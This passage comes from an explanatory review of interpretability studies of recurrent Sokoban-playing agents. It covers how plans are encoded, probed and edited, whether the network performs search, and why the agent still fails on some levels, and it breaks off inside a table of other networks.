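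The kernels encode the rule that pushing a box moves it one square in the direction of the push. A rule that gives the next position from the current position and an action is called a transition model, and the group describes the kernels as part of a learned one. In the trained network, as in the example, the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so routes tend to run straight and turn only when blocked.

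The pattern is clear when the group averages over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that link box-down channels to one another don't match it. The group describes most of these mismatches as the same pattern shifted, or with a square or two added. The layer's gates also make the true update nonlinear. The group tested how much each gate matters by replacing it with its average value at the first tick of every step. Replacing *f*, which scales the old memory, lowered performance by only 2.66%, while replacing *i*, *j* or *o* left the agent unable to solve any level. The group therefore concentrates its kernel analysis on those three gates.

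Each convolution can extend a route by only one square. But the network has several channels for each direction, spread over its layers, and the group suggests that this lets a route advance by more than one square per tick.

If the kernels extend routes, strengthening them should produce longer ones. On boards much larger than those in training, the activity fades as a route grows. The group strengthened the weights that feed the hidden states back into the network, multiplying them by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels as large as 25×25 squares, up from 15×15, and a 40×40 version of a level that it had previously managed at 20×20. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop on the 40×40 level at that strength, so 1.2 is more likely to be right.

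The edit strengthened all the recurrent filters of this kind, although the group presents it as scaling up the plan extension kernels. Strengthening only the filters between path channels worked less well. The result supports the idea that routes fail when their activity fades, but it doesn't show that the plan extension kernels in particular are the cause.

### Stopping at obstacles and backing out

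The same kernels would also extend routes where no push makes sense. In the small example, they would add RIGHT at A2, on the far side of the box, and DOWN at D3, where the box should stop. In the trained network, the encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values at such squares, which cancel these unwanted extensions. Walls also produce negative values.

The kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, which lets the network abandon a route. Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case on a 20×20 level, where a route grew back from the target as a rising column of DOWN arrows. At a junction with a side passage, the stronger linear kernel kept the route going upward. It met a wall, turned, and met another wall. There the gate *o* produced a strongly negative value, which spread back along the route and weakened the arrow at the junction. The route then grew through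 the side passage instead and joined the one coming from the box. The group calls this a form of backtracking.

When the group forced the negative values near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed route and extended it through the wall. The group then repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels. In each case, a planned move lost more than half its activity in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% (± 5.0) of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% (± 3.3) in short-term ones. The group attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions.

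Changing a value from −0.8 to 0.8 removes the negative signal but also adds a positive one, which the kernels would spread to the neighbouring square. Some of the planned moves may have survived because of the added positive signal. Setting the negative values to zero would be a cleaner test of whether they cause the pruning.

### Choosing between directions

In the trained network, short-term box channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, which the group calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. At C2 in the small example, RIGHT has a value of 0.9, and UP and DOWN have 0.3 each. If each direction lost half of the other two's combined value, RIGHT would fall to 0.6, while UP and DOWN would fall to −0.3 and drop out of the plan.

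The group tested this on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the group set the kernels linking the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The inhibition appears early in training. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total, the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves had become positive and the average weight between directions negative. The group describes this change as a sharp transition, but the measure it used reaches its maximum as soon as the two averages have these signs, however small the weights are, and the weights kept growing long afterwards.

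Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can store two different moves for one square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The box-direction label records only the push right, because it covers only the next event. The network stores that push in a short-term channel and the later one in a long-term channel. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term right channel inhibits the short-term down channel through the gate *j*. The inhibition then ends, and the long-term channel's activity passes into the short-term down channel. The group saw this transfer for every direction except up.

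The group used AUC to measure how far ahead each kind of channel predicts moves. AUC is the probability that a channel is more active at a square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. Short-term channels had a high AUC for moves up to about ten steps away. Long-term channels still had a high AUC for later moves, until the end of the episode.

### From the boxes' routes to the agent's next move

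The network derives much of the agent's path from the boxes' routes. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel, shifted up one square. The agent-movement channels also have extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box it will push.

The grid next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting box moves from agent moves. A pooling operation copies the strongest value across the board, and the output layers turn it into the agent's choice of move. After the move, the new observation adds a value of the opposite sign at the agent's new position, which deletes the completed step from the plan.

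### What the account leaves unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't explain how the network decides to leave one box halfway along its route, push another, and return to the first. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network adopts, and they could not find out why.

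Most of the detailed work concerns one trained network. The group trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels with an automatic method. It accepted a label when its AUC was above 0.95. On the original network, this method matched the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. It found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of the other four networks, including two to five long-term ones. All four had the extension pattern in their average weights, and most showed the inhibition between directions. The same structure developed again in these networks, but the group didn't repeat the ablations on them, so it isn't known whether each part matters as much.

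### The case against search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that DRC(3,3) chooses between candidate plans by value, which is part of their definition of search. They found none and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

One attempt used value probes, which the group trained to predict the network's estimate of its future reward. Probes that read a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the estimate's variance, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network stored a separate value for each candidate route, the single-square readings might differ between routes. The group examined these readings by eye and saw no such pattern.

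Probes given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well as those given everything, explaining 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance. The group thinks the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. A longer path incurs more penalties, so this count nearly determines the value.

The probe did not find separate values for different routes, but this is weak evidence that none exist. The network outputs one value for the whole position, so every square had the same label when the probe was trained, and the training did not favor values that differ between routes.

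The other attempt compared the network with A\*, the search program that the group used to find shortest solutions. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore and always expands the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The group estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target. If the network worked similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more positions. The group found little or no relationship between the two.

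That result is evidence against a process that examines positions one at a time in something like A\*'s order, but it is little evidence for or against the kind of growth that the kernels produce. A convolution extends every route at once, so the time it needs depends mainly on the length of the successful route and much less on the number of alternatives. The same 2024 paper reports that levels needing more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions, as we would expect from parallel growth.

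### How the claims changed

Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own agent, and compared how its routes develop to a parallel search from boxes and targets. The kernels in Taufeeque's network provide a mechanism for this growth from both ends, and for some cases where a route disappears.

Taufeeque's group also moved towards that view, then partly moved back. The original title of their 2025 preprint referred to a transition model and a value function. In an early version, they argued that activity in the path channels acts as a value function because it spreads along routes and the strongest route wins. They also described the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning.

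The final title names only path channels and plan extension kernels. In the abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues claim "part of a learned transition model" and a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", and don't mention a value function. They are less cautious in the rest of the final paper, where they still describe the network as implementing bidirectional search. In an appendix, they list four components of a search algorithm, including a value function, and say the paper shows how parts of the network correspond to all four.

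### Does the network meet the definition?

The network generates several partial plans. In the level with two equally good routes, both were active at once. In 2024 the group found no evidence that the network represents more than one plan at a time, so this part of the group's case against search no longer holds.

Whether the network selects by value depends on what counts as a value. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. They edited the starting hidden state so that each route was complete except for its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activity was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

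The training reward favours the shorter route, since six extra pushes add at least 0.6 in penalties. The activity that decided between the routes therefore depended on how soon and how strongly each one reached the target, not on expected reward. In normal play, a shorter route usually connects sooner because all routes grow at a similar speed, so the network tends to pick short routes without comparing their lengths.

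If we called the activity a value because it determines which route survives, any network in which possible responses inhibit one another would also be selecting by value. The definition would then no longer separate search from much simpler processes.

On the other hand, a strict reading of the 2024 definition would exclude some methods that computer scientists call search. Breadth-first search, for example, explores all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring routes, because shorter routes reach the goal first. When run from both ends, it stops when the two sides meet. The network finds a route for a single box in much the same way, so "search" is a reasonable word for this part of what it does, although the 13-square route shows that it isn't guaranteed to find a shortest route.

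Finding a route for one box is much easier than solving a level. A conventional Sokoban search works with complete positions, including all the boxes and the agent, so it can predict that a push will block a corridor that another box needs. A plan extension kernel moves an arrow by one square and can't represent that blockage by itself. Neither group has shown that its network holds two complete solutions, such as two orders for placing the boxes, and chooses between them by predicting their outcomes. The low-confidence conclusion of 2024 still holds for whole solutions.

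The group's method of editing the starting state could help test whether the network takes into account how moving one box affects another. Researchers could give the network two routes for a box, equal in length and activity, one of which would trap another box. If the network consistently settled on the safe route, including in mirrored versions of the level, something in it would have to be responding to the consequences for the other box.

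Bush and colleagues instead require that a planning agent evaluate plans by predicting their consequences. Negative values at walls meet this requirement in a limited way, because they remove a route that would push a box into an obstacle. But in one of Bush's examples, the network dropped a route that no wall blocked, because the agent couldn't have reached the side of the box it needed to push from. Negative values spreading from walls along the box's route don't explain that correction. The network would need information about where the agent can walk, and researchers haven't yet traced how that information reaches the box's route.

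## What do the decoded plans leave out, and how far can they be trusted?

Even if a probe decoded every square correctly, the map of arrows would be an incomplete plan. Each box arrow gives only the next push off its square. The map doesn't show which push comes first, how many moves away it is, which box it will move, or whether another box will later leave the same square in a different direction. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a complete plan also needs the order in which the agent will move the boxes and its path to the next box.

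### One map, two orders

The level below doesn't come from either study. It illustrates what follows from the definitions of the labels.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| 2 | agent | box | floor | target | box | target |

The level needs three pushes, all to the right. The box on B2 has to move to C2 and then D2, and the box on E2 has to move to F2. The box map therefore has RIGHT on B2, C2 and E2, and NEVER everywhere else.

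The order matters because D2, E2 and F2 form a dead-end corridor. If the agent starts by pushing the box on B2, that box lands on C2 and blocks the way in. The agent can then only push that box further in, so the other box stays out of reach. To solve the level, the agent has to walk along the top row, enter the corridor, push the far box, and come back for the near one.

As a plan, the box map is consistent with pushing the boxes in either order. But the labels used for training and scoring come from what the agent does. If it pushes the near box first, it never pushes the far one, so the correct label for E2 becomes NEVER. A network could represent an arrow on E2 and still make the level unsolvable with its first move, and the scoring would count that arrow as a mistake.

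The agent map can restore the order, but how easily depends on the kind of label. The table shows both kinds of label at the start of the successful solution.

| Square | How the agent next enters | How the agent next leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | up | right |
| B1 | right | right |
| C1 | right | down |
| A2 | down | up |
| B2 | right | right |
| C2 | down | right |
| D2 | right | right |
| E2 | right | left |

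The departure labels, which Taufeeque's group used, lead from the agent's square at A2 up to the top row, along it, down to C2 and right to E2, where the agent pushes the far box. The agent then turns back to D2, but the label there still points right, so the labels no longer show the agent's route. Decoding a new map at that moment would give the updated label.

The approach labels that Bush's group used are ambiguous from the first move. From A2, the agent could move up to A1, or right to B2, and the arrow on each square matches the move into it, though one move begins the solution and the other ruins the level. The arrow on C2 settles the choice only indirectly. It shows that the agent will next enter C2 from above, which would be impossible if the near box were already there, because there is a wall below it. Bush and colleagues note the same difficulty in their agent's maps, where it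 is usually unclear which planned path the agent will follow.

A person or a solver could also work out the order from the board, by trying both orders and discarding the one that fails, but that order wouldn't come from the network. This method would produce the successful order even if the agent was about to push the wrong box, hiding the kind of mistake that someone reading the plan would want to find.

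The agent's map also omits repeated visits. In the successful solution, the agent enters C2 three times, moving down, then left, then right, but the label records only the first entry. These are limits of the labels and not necessarily of the network. The long-term path channels in Taufeeque's agent, for example, can store a second push from a square before the first push happens.

### Missing and misdirected arrows

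Real decoded maps also contain errors. The scores Bush and colleagues published for each class can be used to estimate how common each kind of error is. The estimates below are for the single-square probes on layer 2 and assume that the four directions are about equally common.

| Of 100 squares that should have an arrow | Box map | Agent map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arrow | 92 | 83 |
| No arrow | 5 | 6 |
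| Arrow in the wrong direction | 3 | 11 |

The probes also put arrows on squares that should have none, adding about one extra box arrow in every three board positions and about one extra agent arrow per position. A typical position should have about six box arrows and thirteen agent arrows.

The two maps miss similar shares of their arrows, but wrong directions are much more common in the agent map. The agent probe is therefore better at finding the squares the agent will visit than at predicting the direction from which it will enter them.

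Small error rates per square can add up along a route. If the errors were independent, six box arrows in a row would all be correct about 61% of the time, and six agent arrows about 33% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult boards, so the real figures should be higher. The published scores measure accuracy on single squares, not how many whole maps are error-free.

Bush and colleagues also published 18 examples of complete plans, six for each layer. Each example comes from the first step of an episode at which the chosen layer's map contained a full solution, and includes the other two layers' maps from the same step. Those other maps often contain mistakes, with far fewer in the box maps than in the agent maps. The agent maps usually have the right overall shape apart from a few arrows, and most of their errors are on stretches where the agent walks without pushing a box. The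 group suggests that the network first plans the boxes' routes and then adds the agent's moves where it needs them.

The group thinks most of these mistakes are intermediate steps in planning, because they almost always disappear later in the episode and some occur in only one layer, as if the network were trying a variation on its plan.

A mistake can disappear from the map without any change in the plan, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the network completed its plan. Suppose the map is missing an arrow on E2 in the small level above. Once the agent pushes the box off E2, the correct label for that square becomes NEVER, and the map is right. The missing arrow would have to appear before the push to show that the network completed its plan.

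The disagreement between layers is easier to explain if the plan is still being updated, since a change that begins in layer 3 can't reach layer 1 until the next tick. If this delay is the cause, layer 1's map should match layer 3's map from about one tick earlier. But some disagreements may come from the probes, since each layer has its own and they aren't equally accurate.

### Decoding the next box and the next target

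Taufeeque and colleagues trained next-box and next-target probes that could supply some of the missing information. In the small level, a correct next-box probe would mark E2, showing which box goes first.

The group gives no baseline for either probe's F1 score, and simple rules can do fairly well. One rule marks every empty target as the next one. If one of them is the next to be filled, the rule always finds it, but its precision falls as the number of empty targets rises. Its F1 is 40% with four empty targets, 50% with three and 67% with two. The next-target probe's 54.3% is in the middle of this range, so it isn't good evidence that the network represents which target comes next.

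The next-box score is higher, at 74.2%, but a simple rule works well there too. Once the agent has started pushing a box, the next box it moves is often the same one, right in front of the agent. A probe could do well by finding the box beside the agent, without any information about the order of the boxes. A better test would include only the moments when the agent has finished with one box and hasn't yet reached another.

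Even a perfect next-box probe would identify only the first box in the sequence. To recover more of the order, researchers could train a probe to predict how many moves away each arrow's push is, in broad ranges such as one to ten and more than ten. The network seems to have some of this information, because its short-term path channels mainly predict moves up to about ten steps away.

The group's probes for the immediate next action did better, with F1 scores of 91.9% for down, 85.0% for left and 92.2% for right. But these probes predict only one move, and the network needs that information when it acts.

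Because its pacing probe scored poorly, the group also concluded that the network doesn't represent whether the agent is walking in a loop. That conclusion is less certain because the training data exclude the first five steps of every episode, when most loops on medium levels begin. The label also depends on the future, since a walk becomes a loop only when the agent returns to where it started. The low score shows that a linear probe can't reliably detect the loops in the remaining steps, but the network could still have a signal in the opening steps that makes the agent wait, or one that a linear probe can't read.

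### Rejected routes, reasons and goals

The direction labels record only what the agent ends up doing, so a route that the network dropped counts as an error. In one level, the box probe used by Taufeeque and colleagues initially predicts that a box will move down and to the right, but the agent later pushes it another way. The group describes the early predictions as plausible alternatives, but the probe's output doesn't distinguish a rejected route from a decoding error. The group also mentions a probe for "possible box directions" that reached about 30% accuracy, but doesn't define the label.

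None of the labels in the two studies represents a reason for rejecting a route. To look for such a reason, researchers could use a solver to label each possible push by whether it leaves the level solvable. They could then test whether a probe predicts this label better from the network's activations than from the board. If the activations gave clearly better predictions, that would suggest that the network represents a consequence of the push, and not just which push it favours.

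In Taufeeque's agent, a single channel marks the targets (F1 97.8%), and another marks the boxes and targets that are still unsolved (F1 92.8%). But the targets are visible in the input, so this doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve.

Bush and colleagues looked for evidence of a goal in the network by removing the agent from the board. In five such levels, the network still formed routes between boxes and targets. They infer that it searches for plans that connect boxes to targets. The experiment shows that the network can build routes without locating the agent, but the routes could also come from a learned rule that extends a route from every box and target, with no separate representation of a goal. In some of these levels, the whole plan disappeared after many steps, and they can't explain why.

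The network may also represent whether a route is finished. In another five levels, the group removed a wall partway through, which opened a shorter route for a box. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three levels and kept the old one in two. The group suggests that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. But competition between routes could have the same effect. In Taufeeque's agent, active directions suppress others at the same square, so an established route could suppress a new one even if the network doesn't represent the established route as finished.

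### When the agent does not follow the arrow

If the probe marks a square UP but the agent later pushes the box left, this counts as one error in the score, whatever the cause. The table lists three possible causes and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe misread the activations | Read the same activations with other probes |
| The plan was unfinished | Hold the agent still and keep decoding |
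| The agent changed its plan | Keep the old arrow in place and see whether the agent follows it |

Researchers could check for a misreading with a probe that covers neighbouring squares, or one trained on another layer. In Taufeeque's agent, they could also read the path channels directly. If these all give LEFT, the original probe was probably wrong. If they all give UP, a misreading is less likely, although probes trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

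If the plan was unfinished, the arrow should turn left while the agent is held still and receives no new information from the board. But extra time can also change what the agent does, so the researchers would need to run the episode from the same saved state with and without the pause. An arrow that turns left during the pause supports this explanation only if the agent pushes left in both runs.

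To test for a changed plan, researchers could save the activations at the square when the probe reads UP, then restore them at every later tick. If the agent then pushes the box up, the arrow could have guided its behaviour had the network not replaced it. If the agent still pushes left, the arrow may have been a misreading, or activations at other squares may have outweighed it. Unfinished and changed plans aren't sharply distinct, because the network may revise a plan just because it has had more time.

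Sometimes an arrow correctly reflects the plan, but the agent makes the push impossible. This would happen in the small level if the network planned to push both boxes but the agent started with the near one. Researchers could separate these cases by checking whether the predicted push was still possible later in the episode.

A low score can understate how well a probe reads what the network has computed. In the extreme case of levels without an agent, no box will ever move, so the correct label for every square is NEVER and each decoded arrow counts as an error. Yet the arrows form sensible routes.

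### Is the probe reading the agent's own plan?

A powerful enough probe can also score well by computing the label itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers can check for this with a control task, where they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. In Sokoban, they could assign a random direction to each arrangement of walls and boxes around a square. If the probe learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, its original score would be poor evidence that the network had computed a plan.

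Neither group reports a control of this kind. The omission is a minor concern for Bush and colleagues' single-square probes, which have only 160 weights and easily beat the same probes trained on the raw board. Taufeeque and colleagues' larger probes are still simple, but the group reports no raw-board baseline for them.

A harder problem is that the network might represent the best route for a box instead of the route the agent will choose. When the agent plays well, the two are often the same. To distinguish them, researchers could look at pushes the agent makes that aren't in any shortest solution. If the probe predicts these pushes in advance, it is detecting something about this agent's choices. Taufeeque's group has published one shortest solution for each level, which would be a starting point, but a level can have several.

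Much of an edit made with a probe can also fall on channels that don't carry the plan, a problem that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in their own probes. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 3 to a channel that carries the plan and 4 to one that only correlates with it. The smallest edit that raises the probe's logit by 25 adds 3 to the first channel and 4 to the second. The first change raises the logit by 9 and the second by 16, so most of the increase comes from the channel that doesn't carry the plan.

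Strong edits can also push activations outside their normal range, but neither group reports how far its edits pushed them. A safer edit would copy all the activations at a square from another game position in which the agent went on to make the desired push. The network would have produced each copied activation itself, although the combination with the surrounding squares could still be unusual.

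Finally, an edit can work through a direction that the network doesn't normally use, because other parts of the network may respond to a signal along it even if that signal is absent in ordinary play. A successful edit would then show that the direction can control the agent, but not that it normally does. Random vectors sometimes sent Bush's agent along the longer path too, so a change doesn't need a known meaning to affect behaviour.

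To find out whether the network relies on a signal, researchers have to remove it during normal play. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, which lowered the solve rate far more than erasing the other channels did. Bush's edits added signals instead of removing them. A similar test on Bush's agent would remove the part of each square's cell state that lies along the five class directions, at every tick, and measure how many levels the agent still solves. As a control, researchers would remove the same number of random directions. If removing the probe's directions lowered the solve rate, mainly on levels where a hasty first push can lead to failure, and removing random directions did not, this would be good evidence that the agent normally relies on the plan that the probe decodes.

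## Why does an agent with a readable plan still fail?

After two billion training steps, DRC(3,3) fails only seven of the 1,000 unfiltered test levels, a success rate of 99.3%, but it solves just 76.6% of the medium levels. At that rate, it would fail about 11,700 of the 50,000 medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues plot the success rate on hard levels but don't give the number.

| Training steps | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium validation levels solved |
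|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The second billion training steps hardly changed the score on unfiltered levels but raised the score on medium levels by six points, so longer training might have removed more of the medium failures.

A failure means the agent didn't finish within 120 steps. It may have made the level unsolvable, or it may just have been slow. The group doesn't separate these causes, but the average rewards suggest that slowness is less common. A solved level earns 14 points minus 0.1 per step. A failed one earns between zero and three points for boxes left on targets, minus 12 for the 120 steps. The average on medium levels was 4.52, which is possible only if the solved levels took about 44 to 54 steps on average, so most solutions finish well inside the limit.

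The experiment with six thinking steps gives a rough idea of how many failures come from acting too soon. Without thinking steps, the agent failed 23.37% of the medium levels. With them, it solved about three in ten of the levels it had failed, but it also failed some it had solved. Some of the gains may be luck, because any change to the network's starting state can change a close decision. If chance produced as many gains as losses, the remaining gain is a fifth of the original failures. The agent failed the same 16.5% of medium levels with and without the thinking steps.

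### Moving before the plan is ready

Taufeeque and colleagues think the network uses the six thinking steps to form a more complete solution, which then changes what the agent does. The steps might instead help just by delaying the first box, which the agent otherwise places about four steps too early in the levels it solves only with the extra steps. They favor the first explanation because even without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, so the network already has a good deal of computing time before then.

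We can't tell when the agent made its mistake from when it placed the box, though. A box may need several pushes to reach its target, and the first push can already ruin the level. Some of the rescued levels may therefore need only a short delay before that push.

Adding a single arrow was enough to rescue some Cutoff levels, so the network evidently lacked only one part of the plan on those levels when the agent had to move. Pacing gives the agent some extra time in ordinary play, but not enough on the levels that forced thinking rescues.

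An unfinished plan can also make the agent waste moves on a level it still solves. In one medium level, the agent walks back and forth several times before it starts pushing boxes. With six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the right box. The success rate doesn't reflect this fault because the agent solves the level both times.

### When more thinking makes things worse

Extra thinking can also lead the agent to a worse solution. In another medium level, the agent without thinking steps pushes one box part of the way, places two others, and finishes the first on its way to the last. With six thinking steps, it places a different box first and has to double back for the next one. It still solves the level, but the solution is longer. The network may settle on an order for the boxes that isn't the best one.

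Thinking for longer can make the agent fail a level it would otherwise solve. Taufeeque and colleagues tried up to 128 thinking steps on levels from a public archive. The agent solves one of these levels with zero to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. The group doesn't explain why.

The network may be unable to hold a plan indefinitely while nothing on the board changes. After 32 thinking steps, it has run for 96 ticks on the same observation. This agent can't stand still in ordinary play, so its training rarely included long runs of identical observations. Bush and colleagues saw plans disappear on boards without an agent, perhaps for a similar reason.

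That was a different network, and such boards are unusual in other ways, so this is only a hint. Decoding the plan throughout the 32 thinking steps would help explain the failure. If the arrows fade, the network is losing its plan, but if they turn into a different route, it is replacing a good plan with a bad one.

Long thinking can also help. Another level in the archive needs at least 32 thinking steps, and a third needs 128. The group reports that, with one exception, most collections in the archive benefit from two to four thinking steps but not from more. In its results, however, the best number was 16 for three collections and 64 for another. These higher numbers may be due to chance, since the group tried eight settings and some of the gains involve very few levels. In one collection of 40 levels, for example, 16 thinking steps raised the number solved from two to four.

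### Two boxes for one target

In one medium level, the agent pushes a box onto a target on the right side of the board, pushes it off, and puts a second box there. It then swaps them back and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare.

The agent gains no net reward from the loop, because the reward and penalty from each swap cancel out and every step adds a further penalty. A lack of time probably isn't the cause either, because the network gets three more ticks with every move and the loop continues anyway.

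The group compares the loop to Sussman's anomaly, a problem Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that finishes one part of the goal before starting the other has to undo the first part. If it moves C aside and puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to take B off again to move C and free A. The solution mixes the two parts by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

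The agent's failure resembles the Sussman anomaly in that completing one part of the task undoes another. But both parts of Sussman's goal can hold at once, and the only difficulty is the order of the moves. Two boxes can never share a target, so the agent's mistake seems to be in how it matches boxes to targets.

In one example, the agent that Bush and colleagues trained corrected this kind of mistake by the fifth tick. The known mechanisms in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied don't explain how it makes such corrections, or why it fails to make one here. When two boxes approach a target from different sides, the last arrows of their routes are on different squares, so the winner-takes-all competition within a square wouldn't force the network to drop either route. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the network switches from one box to another, which probably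 matters in this loop.

The decoded plan could help locate the fault. If the box map already has an arrow pointing off the target when the first box reaches it, the plan itself is wrong and the agent is following it. If the map shows the box staying on the target but the agent pushes it off anyway, the fault is in the steps that turn the plan into a move, or in the probe.

### Walls that appear and disappear

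A plan can also become wrong after the network forms it, as in the levels where Bush and colleagues changed the walls during an episode. The network replanned around every new wall. In one level, it replaced a straight push down with a detour that went right, down, left and up.

It was less reliable when the group removed a wall and opened a shorter route, as the table shows.

| Planned route before the change | Shorter route that opened | Wall removed after | Did the plan change? |
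|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, down | Right | Step 1 | Yes |
| Around the wall | Down | Step 1 | Yes |
| Left, up, right | Right, up | Step 2 | Yes |
| Up and around the wall | A shorter path | Step 2 | No |
| Right, up, left, down | Left, up | Step 3 | No |

Apart from the tie at step 2, the network kept its old plan when the wall disappeared later. We would expect this if a route becomes harder to replace as it becomes more complete. But there are only five examples, and they cover only the first six steps of each episode. When the wall disappeared after the third step, the example covers just three more steps, and the network might have changed its plan after that.

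The weight analysis may explain why adding a wall has a stronger effect than removing one. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the negative values from a new wall would directly weaken the old plan. Removing a wall takes away a source of negative values near the new route, but the new route must still compete with an old route that is as strong as before. Nobody has checked whether the same mechanisms operate in the agent that was tested with changed walls.

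Ignoring a new opening is less serious than ignoring an obstacle, because the old route still works. The agent wastes some moves but can still solve the level. Walls never changed during training, so the network had no practice at noticing new openings.

### Failures on larger boards

The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because their filters work the same way at every square, but the original output layer only accepts a list of fixed length from a 10×10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced it with linear probes that predict the agent's next move at each square. For each of the four moves, they combined the average probe output over the board, the highest output, and the share of squares with a positive output. They fitted the weights of this combination on 3,000 Boxoban levels to match the original output layer as closely as possible.

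They tested the modified agent on the archive levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps for large boards:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at most 10 squares | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The agent solved some boards with almost four times the area of its training boards. But it failed most of the larger levels and more than half of the levels that would fit on its usual board.

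These levels differ in difficulty as well as size. The archive contains collections by different designers, some made for children and others difficult even for the researchers. With the best thinking time for each collection, the agent solved 61 of the 110 large levels in three easier collections, but only six of the roughly 370 in the others. It also solved none of the 40 levels in another collection, though each has at least one side of 10 squares or fewer. The agent would probably still fail many of the large levels if their boards were smaller.

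#### Is the output layer to blame?

The new output layer chose the same move as the original one 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels. Some failures may therefore come from the new layer choosing the wrong move even when the plan was good.

Most of the disagreements must be harmless, though. If they were independent and each one lost the level, the agent would complete a 30-step solution less than once in a thousand attempts, and it did far better than that. Two moves are often equally good, and after a wasted step the agent can usually return to its route. A wrong push is more dangerous because it may be impossible to undo.

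The group gives no success rate for the new output layer on ordinary Boxoban levels. Comparing that rate with the original 76.6% would show how much the replacement lowers performance. As a second test, researchers could take the archive levels that fit on a 10×10 board, fill the unused squares with walls, and run those levels with the original output layer.

#### Routes that fade

The zig-zag levels separate the plan from the output layer more clearly. They require the agent to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through long vertical lanes. The puzzle is simple, but the route is long. The agent solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15 and none that were 16×16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some lanes but never found the whole route.

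Extra ticks of thinking didn't help because activity fades along the route, as Taufeeque and colleagues later found on large boards. On a 40×40 board, the original network couldn't extend its plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. More ticks can extend a route only if enough activity remains at its end to pass on to the next square.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose each new square on a route receives 80% of the activity of the square before it. After 15 squares, only 3.5% of the original activity is left. Making the weights 1.2 times as strong raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Activity still fades on longer routes, as it did in the real network on much larger levels. Making the weights 1.4 times as strong raises the share to 112%, so activity grows with each square until it reaches its upper limit.

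When activity grows, a wrong route can sustain itself, and the negative values from a wall may be too weak to remove it. This would fit what happened on the 40×40 board with the weights at 1.4 times their original strength, where the plan got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

The strengthened network solved larger zig-zag levels with the same kind of probe-based output layer, so that layer can't have been the main obstacle on them. The group's maps of the box channels show the planned routes reaching farther after the weights were strengthened, which suggests that the main obstacle was the plan itself. Stronger weights could also have made the next move easier for the output layer to read.

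This is the clearest case in which reading the plan helped find and repair a fault. The repair covers only two kinds of purpose-built level, the zig-zags and the larger versions of the level used to study backtracking. The group doesn't report whether the repair helps on the archive's large levels, where long routes are often only part of the difficulty.

### Following a bad plan

Nobody has yet sorted by cause the 16.5% of medium levels that the agent fails both with and without six thinking steps. A solver and a probe could do much of this sorting. For each failed level, the solver would find the first push that made the level unsolvable, and the probe would decode the agent's plan just before that push. If the box map contained the push, the agent followed a bad plan. If the map showed a different push for that box, the probe could be wrong, or the network could have failed to turn its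 plan into the right move. Repeating the test with more thinking time would show which of the bad plans were only unfinished.

A causally represented plan doesn't have to be good, because the definition doesn't require it to solve the level. Following the plan more closely could even make the agent worse. On hard levels, the agent seemed to refuse pushes that would cause a deadlock. If it had made those pushes too, the measured causal effect would have been higher, but more levels would have become unsolvable.

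## Do the same probes and edits work in other agents?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from two DRC(3,3) networks. Both groups also trained networks of other shapes on Sokoban and probed them for plans, but edited only some of them.

| Network | Trained by | Layers or blocks run per move | Training steps | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 1 | 2 billion | Reading only |
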